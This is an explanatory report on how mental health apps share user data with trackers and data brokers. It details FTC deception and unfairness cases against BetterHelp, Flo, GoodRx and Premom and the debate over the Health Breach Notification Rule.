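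The policies of three apps built around a chatbot (Talkie, Ash and Neurofit) did not mention outside AI processing. The apps may run their own models, so this does not prove that the policies left anything out. The study also found that Rosebud, an AI journal, downloaded a list of models that included Google's Gemma, although its policy named only OpenAI, Anthropic and Groq. This is only weak evidence that Rosebud shares data with Google, because Google publishes Gemma for others to run, and Rosebud or one of its named suppliers could use the model without sending Google anything.

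Noah, 7 Cups, Youper and the AI assistant Pi said in their policies that they used what users wrote to train AI models. Wysa and the journaling app Stoic ruled this out. Seven other apps had policies that mentioned AI but did not address training.

Researchers can prove more when they can read the traffic. In May 2026, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) entered test prompts into 42 chatbot websites, seven of them for health, for *Penny for Your Prompts*. They found that 21 sent conversation titles to outside trackers, and 9 sent users' prompts word for word. The titles apparently leaked by accident. A chatbot often writes a short title for each conversation and uses it as the web page's title. Trackers routinely read page titles, such as the headlines on news sites, but a chatbot's titles may summarize what a user has confided. The study covers websites, so its rates do not carry over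 to phone apps.

### Whether an unnamed tracker breaks the law

A privacy policy that doesn't name a tracker may still be legal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to disclose the "recipients or categories of recipients" of personal data. In guidance quoted by Georgiou and colleagues, European regulators say that this will generally mean naming the recipients, and that companies that give categories instead should make them as specific as possible. California's privacy law requires only categories.

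The study counts a tracker as disclosed only if the policy names it, so a mention of "analytics providers" doesn't count. Some of the 108 unnamed trackers may be lawful under a rule that accepts categories. The argument that categories are enough is weaker for the 7 of the 20 usable apps that contained three or more trackers but described them only in generic terms, because a reader is unlikely to guess that "service providers" includes Facebook or an advertising network.

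Section 5 of the FTC Act does not list what a privacy policy must contain, so the FTC would have to show that leaving out a company that receives user data was deceptive. This would rarely be true of a crash-reporting service, but it might be true of an advertising company if the app had promised confidentiality.

A developer's claim not to have known what a common tracker collected is hard to accept, because the makers of these trackers publish that information. Facebook, for example, documents that its SDK automatically records when someone installs or opens an app. Google's terms require developers to tell users about its analytics service, and Meta and AppsFlyer have similar requirements. Meta, AppsFlyer, Amplitude and Sentry also prohibit or restrict sending health information through their tools. Breaking a supplier's terms is not in itself a consumer protection violation, but the terms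 are evidence that the supplier warned the developer.

### Earlier audits

The best evidence of what mental health apps send to trackers comes from an older study, *Assessment of the Data Sharing and Privacy Practices of Smartphone Apps* (Huckvale, Torous and Larsen, 2019). In 2018, the researchers tested 36 popular apps for depression and quitting smoking on Android phones and iPhones. They decrypted the traffic and tagged the contents of each message. Of the 36 apps, 33 sent data to another company, but only 2 of these sent health information that users had entered. One sent information from a health diary and the other sent information about substance use, both to analytics services.

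Far more of the apps (26) sent an identifier such as the phone's advertising ID, which could be enough to link someone to a mental health app. But the results suggest caution about the 2026 figures, because an app can contact several trackers without sending them anything the user wrote.

Whether a policy counts as disclosing data sharing depends on the standard used. Of the 12 apps that sent data to Facebook's analytics service, 9 described the practice in general terms, but only 6 named Facebook. For the 29 apps that sent data to Google or Facebook, the paper's abstract reports that 12 disclosed this accurately, while its results section reports that 17 disclosed it. Anyone who quotes the lower figure should mention the higher one. The most useful finding for a deception case is that three apps sent data to other companies although their policies said they would not.

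In Consumer Reports tests between August and December 2020, BetterHelp, Talkspace, Wysa and Sanity & Self sent data to Facebook. Talkspace, which connects users with therapists, mentioned only Facebook and Twitter in its policy, but the testers saw its app send data to five companies, including Facebook. Talkspace replied that the data it shared with Facebook covered only what users did before they started therapy. That is not very reassuring, because people usually fill in intake questionnaires before therapy starts. Wysa responded to the tests by obscuring the phone identifiers it sent to Facebook.

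Reviewers at Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, mainly read privacy policies and checked basic security, such as whether an app accepted "1" as a password. Mozilla Foundation's *Are Mental Health Apps Better or Worse at Privacy in 2023* (2023) compares two rounds of these reviews. In 2022, Mozilla gave 23 of 27 apps a warning label. A year later, about 8 of the 27 had improved in some way, and about 17 had got worse or were still bad.

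| Audit | Apps | When | How the auditors checked | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huckvale and colleagues | 36 for depression or quitting smoking | 2018 | Decrypted traffic, policies | 33 sent data to other companies; 2 sent health information users had entered |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 7 popular mental health apps | 2020 | Code, traffic, policies, app design | 4 seen sending data to Facebook |
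| Mozilla Foundation | 27, then the same 27 and 5 more | 2022 and 2023 | Mostly policies and basic security | 23 of 27 received warnings in 2022; about 8 improved by 2023 |
| Georgiou and colleagues | 25 for therapy or coaching | 2026 | Code, traffic, policies | 24 contained a tracker their policy did not name |

These audits do not show whether apps share more or less than they used to. In 2018, 92% of the apps tested sent data to another company, and in 2026 all 20 of the usable apps contacted a tracker. These figures are not comparable because the earlier sample included iPhone apps and apps for smokers, while the later one was limited to Android and included AI companions. The studies also counted different things, since a company that receives data from an app is not always a tracker.

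Mozilla reviewed the same 27 apps twice, but some of the improvements it reported were stronger password rules or clearer rights to delete data, neither of which concerns advertising. Its count of 17 apps also combines those that got worse with those that stayed bad.

Comparing a single app across audits is also difficult. Consumer Reports saw Wysa contact Facebook in 2020, but the 2026 study does not list Facebook among the services Wysa contacted. Wysa may have stopped, but the 2026 list includes only trackers that static analysis had already found in the code, and static analysis of Wysa missed Facebook in 2020. For 7 Cups, the audits found no outside companies in 2020 and three in 2026, all of which provide analytics or crash reports rather than advertising.

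A study of the trend would have to apply the same test to the same apps over several years. Public archives keep old versions of Android apps, so researchers could already search each year's version for the same list of trackers. Reconstructing old traffic would be harder, because old versions may no longer work with the companies' current servers.

### What data brokers offer for sale

Audits of apps cannot show whether the data later reaches data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal information. For a Duke University thesis, *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans' Mental Health Data*, Kim (2023) contacted 37 brokers directly, told them she was a researcher and asked what mental health data they could sell her. Of the 26 that responded, 11 were willing to sell the data she wanted.

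Some of the data was cheap enough for almost any buyer. One firm charged 20 cents a record for 10,000 records, and 6 cents a record for 435,780, or about $26,000. Others sold a year's access, in some cases for $100,000 or more. Some offered only aggregated or de-identified data, and several were unclear about whether buyers could identify the people in it. But one broker advertised the names and postal addresses of people with depression, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions, and was willing to work within Kim's budget of $2,500.

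The 10 brokers Kim dealt with most closely asked why she wanted the data, but she saw little sign that they checked her answers. The one that offered names and addresses asked to approve a sample of the letter she would send. It rejected her first draft, which said someone in the household might have been diagnosed with depression or anxiety, because the letter mentioned ailments. The broker was thus willing to sell a list of people with depression if the letter did not tell them why they were on it. Kim found no controls to ensure that a buyer would send the approved letter.

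Kim's evidence consists largely of claims in brokers' brochures and from their sales staff, and she could not determine how the brokers had calculated their accuracy figures. One broker sold "ailment predictions" that it said were 77% to 85% accurate, so at least some of the data was guesswork about people's health. Someone on such a list may never have had the condition, but an insurer or scammer who bought the list might still treat them as if they did.

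The study is also older than its publication date. The library record for the thesis, *Your Mental Health Data is For Sale!* (Kim, 2021), is dated December 2021, so the brokers made their offers before the FTC brought its cases against GoodRx, BetterHelp and the companies that followed.

Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy counted 60 media outlets that had cited the report soon after it appeared. Some coverage went further than the evidence. PBS titled an interview *Personal user data from mental health apps being sold, report finds*, but the brokers' offers did not show that the data came from apps. One broker said its health data came from consumers themselves, which could mean surveys, and Kim did not trace any list to a particular app.

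Georgiou and colleagues argue that trackers such as Facebook's and AppsFlyer's supply data to the same advertising and data market that brokers use. That is plausible, but neither study traces a record from an app to a broker. To do that, an investigator would need the broker's purchase records or supplier contracts, which a test on a phone cannot provide.

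## Proving a false privacy promise in the BetterHelp case

An audit can show that an app sends data to an advertising platform. To prove deception, the FTC must also show that the company led users to believe otherwise. The FTC had strong evidence of both in its case against BetterHelp because it could demand the company's records and question its staff. BetterHelp settled in 2023 without admitting the allegations, so no court ruled on them.

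### The elements of deception

The FTC (1983) set out the three elements of deception in a policy statement. The first element is a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers. The FTC does not have to show that anyone was misled. An omission counts if it makes what the company did say misleading. For example, a therapy app that lists its reasons for sharing data may deceive users by leaving out advertising.

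Second, the FTC considers how a reasonable consumer would understand the claim. If a company aims its product at a particular group, such as terminally ill people, the agency takes the viewpoint of a reasonable member of that group. For a therapy app, that would presumably be someone looking for help with their mental health. When a claim has several reasonable meanings, the company is liable if any of them is false.

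Third, the claim must be material, meaning it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, though a company can offer evidence that they are not. The FTC also treats a material deception as likely to injure consumers, so its deception charges against BetterHelp did not require proof of a separate harm, such as a user losing a job or an insurance policy.

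### The earlier case against Flo

In January 2021, the FTC had already brought a simpler case of this kind against Flo Health, the maker of a period-tracking app. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Flo Health, Inc*, Flo said in its privacy policies that it might share some personal data with other companies, but not information about users' cycles, pregnancies or symptoms. It also promised never to give "any data related to health" to two marketing and analytics companies, AppsFlyer and Flurry.

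Flo allegedly broke these promises through the names it gave to events in its app. When a user entered the week of her pregnancy, the app recorded an event called "R_PREGNANCY_WEEK_CHOSEN". SDKs in the app sent such events to Facebook, AppsFlyer, Flurry and others, along with an identifier for her phone. The event's name alone revealed that she was pregnant, so the FTC could show that the promises were false by comparing them with the event names.

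The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2019 that it had intercepted this kind of data on its way to Facebook. Flo stopped sending health information to Facebook the next day. It received more than 300 complaints, and more than 100 users asked it to delete their data or said they were deleting the app. This is good evidence that the promise was material, because users changed their behavior when they learned it was false.

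All seven counts against Flo alleged misrepresentation. Three concerned its promises about users' data, and four concerned its claim to follow Privacy Shield, a set of rules for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States. Such charges would have been hard to bring against a company that had made no such claims.

### What BetterHelp promised during sign-up

Like Flo, BetterHelp made promises in its privacy policies, which few people read, but it also made them on the screens where people entered their information. According to the FTC's complaint, its questionnaire asked about depression, suicidal thoughts, religion, sexual orientation and problems with intimacy. The company directed Christian, LGBTQ and teenage users to separate brands. Teenagers answered the questions before BetterHelp obtained a parent's consent.

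| Where the promise appeared | What BetterHelp told people | When |
|---|---|---|
| Above each question | It wanted "general and anonymous background information" | Until November 2021 |
| Medication question | "any information provided in this questionnaire will stay private between you and your counselor" | At least August 2017 to December 2020 |
| Medication question | "this information" would stay private | From December 2020 |
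| Medication question | "your health information" would stay private | January to September 2021 |
| Sign-up for Faithful, Pride and Teen Counseling | Email addresses would be "never shared, sold, or disclosed to anyone" | At least August 2017 to as late as December 2020 |
| Cookie banner | "We never sell or rent any information you share with us" | September to October 2020 |
| Every page | A seal implied that BetterHelp complied with HIPAA | September 2013 to December 2020 |

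The first promise on the medication screen was the easiest to disprove because it covered every answer in the questionnaire. The December 2020 wording could be read as covering only the answer about medication. Under the January 2021 wording, BetterHelp could argue that some of what it shared, such as an email address, was not health information.

These edits matter less than they may seem to, because the FTC alleges that BetterHelp curtailed the sharing in December 2020. BetterHelp therefore displayed its broadest promise during the years when it was allegedly breaking that promise.

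BetterHelp displayed a HIPAA seal next to seals from other organizations, and its customer service staff told people that the company was "HIPAA certified". The FTC alleges that no government agency or other outside party had reviewed BetterHelp's practices. HIPAA did not apply to hundreds of its therapists, and the company did not know which ones. BetterHelp removed the seal after the FTC formally demanded information from it.

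The FTC does not enforce HIPAA, but in letters to people who commented on the settlement, it said it would hold companies accountable for false claims of HIPAA certification (FTC, 2023). A company can therefore break the FTC Act by falsely claiming to comply with a health privacy law that does not bind it.

### What BetterHelp allegedly did with the data

The FTC alleges that, between 2013 and December 2020, BetterHelp used and disclosed information from the sign-up process for advertising. The table gives the main examples.

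| Period | Information | Platform | People affected | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Email addresses of all current and former users | Facebook | Nearly 2 million | Ask them to refer their friends |
| January 2017 to October 2018 | Email addresses | Facebook | Over 170,000 | Win them back and find new users |
| November 2017 to October 2020 | LGBTQ identity's effect on mental health | Facebook | About 600,000 | Find people with similar traits |
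| July 2018 to January 2019 | Email addresses, including some from Pride and Faithful Counseling | Criteo | Over 70,000 | Retargeting |
| October 2018 to November 2020 | "Good" or "fair" financial status | Facebook | Over 3.5 million | Find new users |
| November 2018 to March 2020 | Previous therapy | Facebook | Over 1.5 million | Retargeting and improving advertisements |
| January 2019 | Email and IP addresses | Snapchat | About 5.6 million | Retargeting |
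| January to December 2020 | Becoming a paying user | Facebook | Over 180,000 | Find new users |

Retargeting means showing advertisements to people who have already visited a company's site, like the reminders Nora might see on Instagram.

The October 2017 figure may include people who opened accounts but never paid. The FTC says BetterHelp has had "over 2 million" paying users since 2013. More than 917,000 of them joined in the United States between 2018 and 2020, after the upload.

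Unlike Flo, BetterHelp disguised its events. It labeled a yes to the question about previous therapy "AddToWishlist". Facebook could not have learned from the label alone that this concerned therapy, but the FTC alleges that in July 2018 a BetterHelp marketing analyst told the Facebook employee who handled BetterHelp's account that the event meant a user had been in therapy before.

This is some of the FTC's best evidence because it connects a specific answer to a specific disclosure. An outside auditor who intercepted the event would probably have mistaken it for routine shopping data. It is less clear whether Facebook's advertising systems ever used the analyst's explanation, but telling Facebook was enough to break BetterHelp's promise to keep the answer between the user and her counselor.

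BetterHelp's conduct also seems more deliberate than Flo's. Flo used its events partly to improve its app, and the FTC says Facebook did not know the events included health data. BetterHelp allegedly chose the lists and answers it wanted Facebook to use for advertising.

### How much depends on email addresses

Many of the disclosures in the table included email addresses but no questionnaire answers, so they count as health information only if an address shared by a therapy service reveals that its owner is seeking therapy. In later guidance for businesses, FTC staff described health information as anything that "enables an inference" about a person's health.

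BetterHelp's staff gave this argument some support. A senior employee acknowledged at an FTC hearing that people want to keep the fact that they are in therapy private, and that some even hide their identity from their therapist. Customer service staff told users that their email addresses were "Protected Health Information", a HIPAA term. Using the term makes it harder for the company to argue that an address revealed nothing about health, although it did not make HIPAA apply.

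Most of the deception case would probably hold without the argument that the email addresses were themselves health information. BetterHelp had promised users of Faithful, Pride and Teen Counseling that it would not share their email addresses, so sharing them broke the promise either way. Its privacy policies also listed the purposes for which it would use and disclose addresses. The event about previous therapy disclosed an actual answer about mental health. The argument adds scale, because under it the upload of more than 7 million addresses disclosed health information about all of those people.

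### Whether the privacy policy corrected the promises

BetterHelp's best defense on the facts might have been that it eventually disclosed the advertising in its privacy policy. The FTC describes four stages:

| Policy in force from | What BetterHelp told readers |
|---|---|
| August 2013 | It listed purposes for using and disclosing data, and advertising was not among them |
| November 2018 | It would use and disclose data only for limited purposes, which did not include advertising |
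| September 2019 | It might use data for advertising, but the purposes for disclosing data still did not include it |
| September 2020 | It might both use and disclose data for advertising |

Even in the last version, BetterHelp did not tell readers that platforms could use the data for their own purposes, such as research.

The FTC's reading of the 2019 policy is open to dispute. In its 2020 investigation of BetterHelp, Jezebel noted that the company said it might disclose "minimum necessary information" to partners for purposes including "targeted content". The reporters thought this wording technically covered the sharing they had found but did not convey what that sharing meant for users. A court might have had to decide which reading was right for the period from September 2019 to September 2020.

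The FTC's stronger answer is the design of the site. BetterHelp showed its assurances in large text that people could not avoid, and linked to its privacy policy in small, faint text at the bottom of the page. Under the 1983 statement, accurate fine print may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable consumers may read only the headline. A company can also break the law by deceiving people at first contact, even if they learn the truth before they buy. This matters for an intake questionnaire because Nora gives up her privacy when she answers, well before she reaches the payment page.

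### BetterHelp's denials in 2020

Jezebel signed up for BetterHelp and intercepted the data that the app sent. The app notified Facebook each time the user opened it, and sent Facebook data about every message to the therapist, such as when the user sent it, but not the contents. The reporters then downloaded their own records from Facebook and found matching entries, which is good evidence that Facebook had linked the activity to an account.

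An analytics company, MixPanel, received answers from the questionnaire under a random number instead of a name. The answers included when the user had last had a plan to kill herself. The FTC's case focused on advertising platforms, so it gives little guidance on whether sending such answers to an analytics company would also be deceptive.

BetterHelp told Jezebel that it used standard tools that did not include "any personally identifiable information". After Jezebel published its report in February 2020, angry users contacted the company. According to the FTC, BetterHelp gave its customer service staff scripted replies saying that users' health information was protected and "not exposed" to Facebook. Insurers and patient advocacy companies representing tens of thousands of users also asked whether BetterHelp had shared health information, and senior employees told each of them that it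 had not.

The FTC included these denials in one of its deception counts. They are also evidence that privacy was material, because the company was trying to reassure customers who might otherwise have left. They weaken any argument that the earlier promises were just out of date, since BetterHelp made the denials after reporters had shown it what the app was sending.

The FTC's evidence that users paid a premium for privacy is weaker. Under the 1983 statement, a feature can be shown to be material partly by evidence that a product with it costs more than a comparable product without it. But the FTC did not compare BetterHelp's price with that of a similar service that made no privacy claims. It probably did not need to, because it presumes that express claims are material.

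### The eight counts

The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* divides the charges into two for unfairness and six for deception.

| Count | Charge | Type |
|---|---|---|
| I | Failing to take reasonable measures to protect health information | Unfairness |
| II | Collecting, using and disclosing health information without affirmative express consent | Unfairness |
| III | Not telling users that it disclosed health information for advertising and for the recipients' own purposes | Deception by omission |
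| IV | Not telling users that it used health information for advertising | Deception by omission |
| V | Promising not to disclose health information for advertising or the recipients' own purposes | False claim |
| VI | Promising not to use health information for advertising | False claim |
| VII | Promising to disclose health information only to the user's therapist | False claim |
| VIII | Implying that a government agency or other outside party had confirmed that it met HIPAA's requirements | False claim |

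Counts III to VI cover different versions of BetterHelp's privacy policy. Until November 2018, the policy listed purposes for handling user data without mentioning advertising, so the FTC charged BetterHelp with omitting it. After that, the policy claimed that the listed purposes were the only ones, so the FTC could charge BetterHelp with making a false claim.

Count VII was probably the easiest to prove, because the FTC had to show only the promise on the medication screen and one disclosure of health information to Facebook.

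The unfairness counts do not require a false promise. For Count I, the FTC alleges that in 2017 BetterHelp let a recent graduate with no marketing experience decide which users' health information to upload to Facebook, and that it gave staff no privacy training specific to its advertising until 2021. For Count II, the FTC relied on BetterHelp's failure to obtain affirmative express consent, which is a specific, informed yes given by a clear action. But the FTC also had to allege substantial injury, and part of the injury it described was the higher price people paid because of the false promises. A case against an app that had promised nothing would lack that part of the injury.

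These two counts were the main legal claims the FTC added to the approach it had used against Flo. The FTC also extended health information from explicit event names to email addresses, and challenged promises made on screen as well as in a policy. Unlike Flo's settlement, BetterHelp's required a payment for refunds.

### BetterHelp's reply

Responding to the settlement, BetterHelp said the allegations concerned "limited, encrypted information" used to make its advertising more effective. It called this an "industry-standard practice" among some of the largest health providers, and said the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing. It also said it had never given advertisers members' names or clinical data from therapy sessions, and that nobody had paid it for information about members.

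BetterHelp was largely right that the practice was common. Nearly all US hospitals used trackers in 2021, and Jezebel found that BetterHelp's competitor Talkspace also told Facebook whenever someone opened its app. But a common practice can still be deceptive. The fact that sharing was common might suggest that reasonable users expected it from a company that had said nothing about it, but it is a weak defense for one that told users their answers would stay between them and their counselors.

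The practice also seems to have conflicted with Facebook's Business Tools Terms, which BetterHelp had agreed to. As the FTC quoted them in the Flo case, the terms prohibited companies from sending data that they knew or should have known included health information. The FTC did not charge BetterHelp with breaking them.

The rest of the reply mostly addresses charges that the FTC did not make. The FTC's case was about email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire answers, and did not depend on names or the content of therapy sessions. BetterHelp could also break a promise not to share data even if nobody paid it for the data. It presumably used "encrypted" to mean hashed, and hashing did not stop Facebook from matching email addresses to accounts.

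The FTC had criticized BetterHelp for accepting the platforms' standard contracts, which let the platforms use the data for their own purposes. The law firm Wyrick raised a better objection, that many companies lack the bargaining power to change those contracts. This is a reasonable concern for a small app, but the app can still decide not to send health information to the platform, or ask users for consent first.

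BetterHelp admitted no wrongdoing, but Jezebel observed it sharing some data with Facebook, independently of the FTC. The details that only an investigation could uncover, such as the meaning of "AddToWishlist" and the scripted replies, remain allegations.

### Commissioner Wilson and the Health Breach Notification Rule

The FTC reported that its four commissioners voted unanimously for the settlement in March 2023. Christine Wilson, a Republican, added a concurring statement in which she considered whether the agency could also have charged BetterHelp under the Health Breach Notification Rule. The rule requires certain companies that hold health records outside HIPAA to notify users and the FTC of a breach, which can include sharing data without permission. Companies that break the rule can face civil penalties.

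The rule applies only to records that can draw information from multiple sources. In a passage quoted in Frier Levitt's *FTC Orders Virtual Mental Health Platform to Pay $7.8 Million*, Wilson acknowledged that someone could argue BetterHelp was covered. But she concluded it was not, because users supplied the information themselves and BetterHelp did not collect more from anywhere else. She therefore thought the FTC was right to leave the charge out.

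The commissioners had disagreed about the rule since the Flo case. Chopra and Slaughter (2021) argued in *Joint Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra and Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter* that the FTC should have charged Flo under the rule. Users could sync Flo with other apps, so its records could draw on several sources, and it had not told users about the alleged sharing. The FTC had never enforced the rule at that point, but they replied that if Flo had not known about its duties, that might affect whether it owed penalties, not whether the FTC could charge it.

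Later in 2021, the FTC adopted a broad reading of the rule in a policy statement. Under this reading, the rule covered an app if it could draw on multiple sources, such as users' own entries and data from another service, according to JD Supra's *FTC Issues Policy Statement on Privacy Breaches by Connected Health Apps*. Wilson dissented, objecting that the statement contradicted the agency's existing guidance and cut short a process for revising the rule that was already open to public comment, PYMNTS reported.

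Her reasoning about BetterHelp is persuasive if the test is what an app actually collects, but less conclusive under the 2021 statement, where the test is what an app can collect. An enforcer might also argue that therapists are a second source, because their messages to a user add information about that user. But most of the alleged sharing ended before the FTC issued the statement, so BetterHelp could have objected that the agency was applying a new interpretation to old conduct.

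The FTC revised the rule in April 2024. Craig Wilson's *New FTC Rule Requires Digital Health Companies To Notify Users* (2024) named BetterHelp among the companies that would face more scrutiny as a result.

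## Charges other than deception, from GoodRx to Cerebral

The FTC could compare BetterHelp's specific promises with the company's records, but it has less to compare when a company says little about privacy. Deception charges are also brought under Section 5, and the agency generally can't obtain civil penalties, which are fines paid to the government, for a first violation of Section 5 alone.

In four cases from 2023 and 2024, the FTC added charges that avoid one or both of these problems.

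| Charge | What the FTC must show | Needs a false promise? | Penalty for a first violation? | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfairness under Section 5 | Substantial injury that users can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | No | No | All four |
| Health Breach Notification Rule | A company outside HIPAA shared or lost data from a personal health record and didn't notify people | No | Yes | GoodRx, Premom |
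| Opioid Addiction Recovery Fraud Prevention Act | An unfair or deceptive practice involving addiction treatment | Not if the practice is unfair | Yes | Monument, Cerebral |
| Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) | An online subscription with unclear terms, no informed consent or no simple way to cancel | No | Yes | Cerebral |

To obtain penalties, the government must also show that the company knew its conduct was illegal, or that the circumstances imply it knew. In 2024 the maximum penalty was $51,744 per violation.

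The FTC also charged deception in all four cases, and all four companies settled. The cases therefore don't establish whether the other charges would succeed against a company that had made no privacy promises.

### GoodRx and the names of drugs

GoodRx offers prescription drug coupons, which users find by searching for a drug or condition. According to the FTC's complaint, reprinted in Proteus Cyber's *GoodRx repeatedly violated promises* (2023), GoodRx began sending Facebook the details of these searches in 2017, including the drug, the related condition, the quantity, the pharmacy and the user's IP address. In May 2019, GoodRx set its pixel to add names, email addresses and phone numbers. Google, Branch, the advertising company Criteo and the communications company Twilio also received health information.

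The name of a drug can reveal a psychiatric condition as clearly as an answer to a questionnaire. From August 2017 to March 2018, GoodRx targeted Facebook advertisements at people who had visited its pages for five drugs, including quetiapine, an antipsychotic, and zolpidem, a sleeping pill.

In August 2019, GoodRx uploaded lists of people who had bought particular drugs and named each custom audience after the drug, such as "atorvastatin claims". Four months earlier, it had quietly deleted a promise never to give advertisers information that revealed a health condition. The FTC could still rely on narrower promises, including one to use prescription data only in limited cases to provide services. But a company can weaken a deception case by editing its privacy policy, whereas charges of unfairness or of violating the Health Breach Notification Rule don't depend on the policy's wording.

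The FTC alleged that GoodRx shared sensitive information about millions of users, but gave no exact number. The 55.4 million cited in the complaint is the total number of people who had visited or used the site or app since January 2017. For its claim under the Health Breach Notification Rule, the FTC alleged only that the breaches involved more than 500 people.

In February 2020, after Consumer Reports exposed the sharing, GoodRx conceded that in its Facebook advertising "we were not living up to our own standards" and said it had stopped sharing such data with Facebook. The FTC alleges that the pixel kept sending information about several thousand users until November, because their browsers had stored a copy of the pixel.

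Of the eight counts against GoodRx, five alleged misrepresentation, two alleged unfairness and one alleged a violation of the Rule.

### What counts as a breach

As it stood in 2023, the Rule covered "personal health records", meaning electronic records of health information that could come from multiple sources and were largely controlled by the individual. GoodRx's records fitted this definition well. Users entered some of the information themselves, and GoodRx also received purchase records from companies that manage drug benefits and prescription details from health professionals. Users could track their prescriptions and refills in their accounts.

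The Health Breach Notification Rule defined a breach as the acquisition of health information without the individual's authorization, which covers more than theft by hackers. The FTC therefore argued that GoodRx caused a breach each time it sent such information to Facebook without permission. GoodRx had notified nobody. The FTC described the case as its first enforcement action under the Rule, which it had adopted more than 13 years earlier.

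The agency used the Rule again in May 2023 against Easy Healthcare, the developer of the fertility app Premom. The FTC said hundreds of thousands of people used the app, but not how many were affected. Premom allegedly sent health information to Google and AppsFlyer in event names. One event was called "Calendar/Report/LogFertility", according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces Second Enforcement Action Under Health Breach Notification Rule*. Two analytics companies based in China, Umeng and Jiguang, allegedly received users' precise locations, social media account information and device identifiers that users could not reset.

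Premom also drew on several sources, importing temperatures from Bluetooth thermometers and data from other apps. According to Davis Polk's *FTC brings enforcement action under Health Breach Notification Rule against fertility app*, the complaint's eight counts included deception, unfairness for sharing health information without consent, and failure to notify users under the Rule.

The Rule is less useful against many mental health companies. Commissioner Wilson thought it did not cover BetterHelp, whose information came from its users. The Rule also excludes companies to the extent that HIPAA covers them, which probably explains why the FTC did not use it against Monument and Cerebral, both of which had reported breaches to HHS under HIPAA.

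### How the FTC widened the Rule

The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009 required the FTC to write the Rule. The commissioners voted 3 to 2 along party lines to adopt the agency's 2021 policy statement on the Rule, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Adopts Policy Statement on Privacy Breaches by Health Apps*.

Besides reading "multiple sources" broadly, the statement treated sharing data without a user's permission as a breach. Loyola University Chicago's *FTC has Health Apps and Wearable Tech Vendors in its Sight* describes this as an extension of the Rule, which it says did not previously cover deliberate disclosures. That is debatable, because the 2009 definition did not limit breaches to accidents or theft. But the FTC had never used the definition this way, so companies had reason to be surprised.

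Commissioner Noah Phillips, who dissented, thought breach notices were an unworkable remedy for apps whose business depends on sharing health data, PYMNTS reported. Such an app might have to send notices continually. But a company can avoid this by getting users' authorization before it shares their data, because authorized sharing is not a breach. The Rule may therefore do more to encourage companies to ask for consent than to inform users afterward.

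Lina Khan, the FTC's chair at the time, also saw limits to the Rule. She called the use of health information for advertising the "more fundamental problem", according to the FTC's announcement.

The FTC proposed amendments in May 2023, and adopted them on April 26, 2024. InsuranceNewsNet's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) reprints the notice that the government published on May 30. The amended Rule covers unauthorized disclosures and applies to far more apps. For example, suppose Nora records a panic attack in a mood diary that no doctor has anything to do with:

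1. The diary tracks mental health, so under the amended Rule it is a health care service.
2. Its developer supplies that service, and is therefore a health care provider.
3. Nora's entry is health information, because a provider received it.
4. The diary can also import data from her watch, so it has the "technical capacity" to draw on multiple sources and is a personal health record.
5. If the developer sends the entry to an advertising platform without her authorization, that is a breach, and it must notify her.

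### Whether Congress allowed this

Two commissioners voted against the amendments. In *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, Joined by Commissioner Andrew Ferguson*, Holyoak (2024) argued that the FTC had gone beyond the law Congress wrote.

Holyoak's main argument concerns the second step in Nora's example. The law protects information that a "health care provider" creates or receives. It defines providers by listing hospitals and similar institutions, then doctors, psychologists and other medical professionals, and finally "any other person furnishing health care services or supplies". The majority placed app developers in the last group. She replied that courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it, and that an app developer is not similar to a hospital or a doctor.

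According to Holyoak, the majority answered that her reading would make the last phrase redundant, and that HHS also defines health care broadly. She responded that a phrase can have a narrow meaning without being redundant, and that HHS has never treated app developers in general as providers.

HHS's definition gives the majority some support. The part Holyoak quotes includes counseling and assessment related to a person's mental condition, which could describe a chatbot that assesses depression, but the definition is harder to apply to an app that only stores what users type. Her best point is that the amended definition is circular: the developer becomes a provider by offering the app, and the information counts as health information because the developer received it.

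The dissenters also objected to the "technical capacity" test. Congress described health information that "can be drawn from multiple sources". The amended Rule can cover an app with only one source of health information if the app could draw any other kind of information from somewhere else. Commenters had told the FTC that nearly every app can do this. The word "can" supports the majority's focus on what an app is able to do. But Congress was describing health information, so the dissenters have the better argument that the second source must supply health information too.

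The majority said the Rule would apply only to apps "more than tangentially relating to health". Holyoak pointed out that neither the law nor the Rule contains this limit, and that the public had no chance to comment on it. She asked whether the Rule would cover a gas station's loyalty app if the station sold Advil, and whether it would if the station also sold cough medicine and pregnancy tests. Companies need to know whether they are covered even if they never have a breach, because a covered company must tell its service providers that it is covered.

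This uncertainty matters less for a therapy app or mood diary, because the amended Rule explicitly lists mental health. A general chatbot that some users treat as a therapist would be a harder case.

Finally, Holyoak argued that the amendments were unnecessary because commissioners from both parties had agreed to apply the old Rule to GoodRx. That agreement shows that the old Rule could cover apps that collect records from elsewhere, but not that it could cover a self-contained mood diary, and Wilson's view of BetterHelp suggests that it could not.

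A company challenging the amendments in court has a better chance of winning now than when the FTC adopted them, because in June 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws.

### The withdrawal of the 2021 statement

On September 9, 2026, the FTC withdrew the policy statement but not the Rule. In its notice, quoted in CyberScoop's *FTC rescinds policy statement requiring health apps to notify customers*, the agency said the statement had "provided minimal benefit and has been superseded by rulemaking". ASHE's *FTC rescinds policy statement extending breach notification rule to apps, devices* identifies that rulemaking as the 2024 update. MLex's *US FTC withdraws Health Breach Notification Rule policy statement* (2026) reports that the FTC also called the statement "obsolete".

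Some headlines, such as MSSP Alert's *FTC withdraws health app data breach notification policy*, gave the impression that apps no longer had to notify users. CyberScoop's headline could be read the same way, although the site updated its article two days later to clarify the effect of the withdrawal. An FTC spokesperson told CyberScoop that the 2024 Rule still covers health apps.

The withdrawal therefore changes little in law, because the amended Rule is binding and the statement only explained how the FTC read the Rule. For conduct before the amendments, the FTC can still rely on the 2009 text, as Wilson did in the GoodRx case. She wrote that a plain reading of the Rule, without the 2021 statement, was enough to show that GoodRx had violated it.

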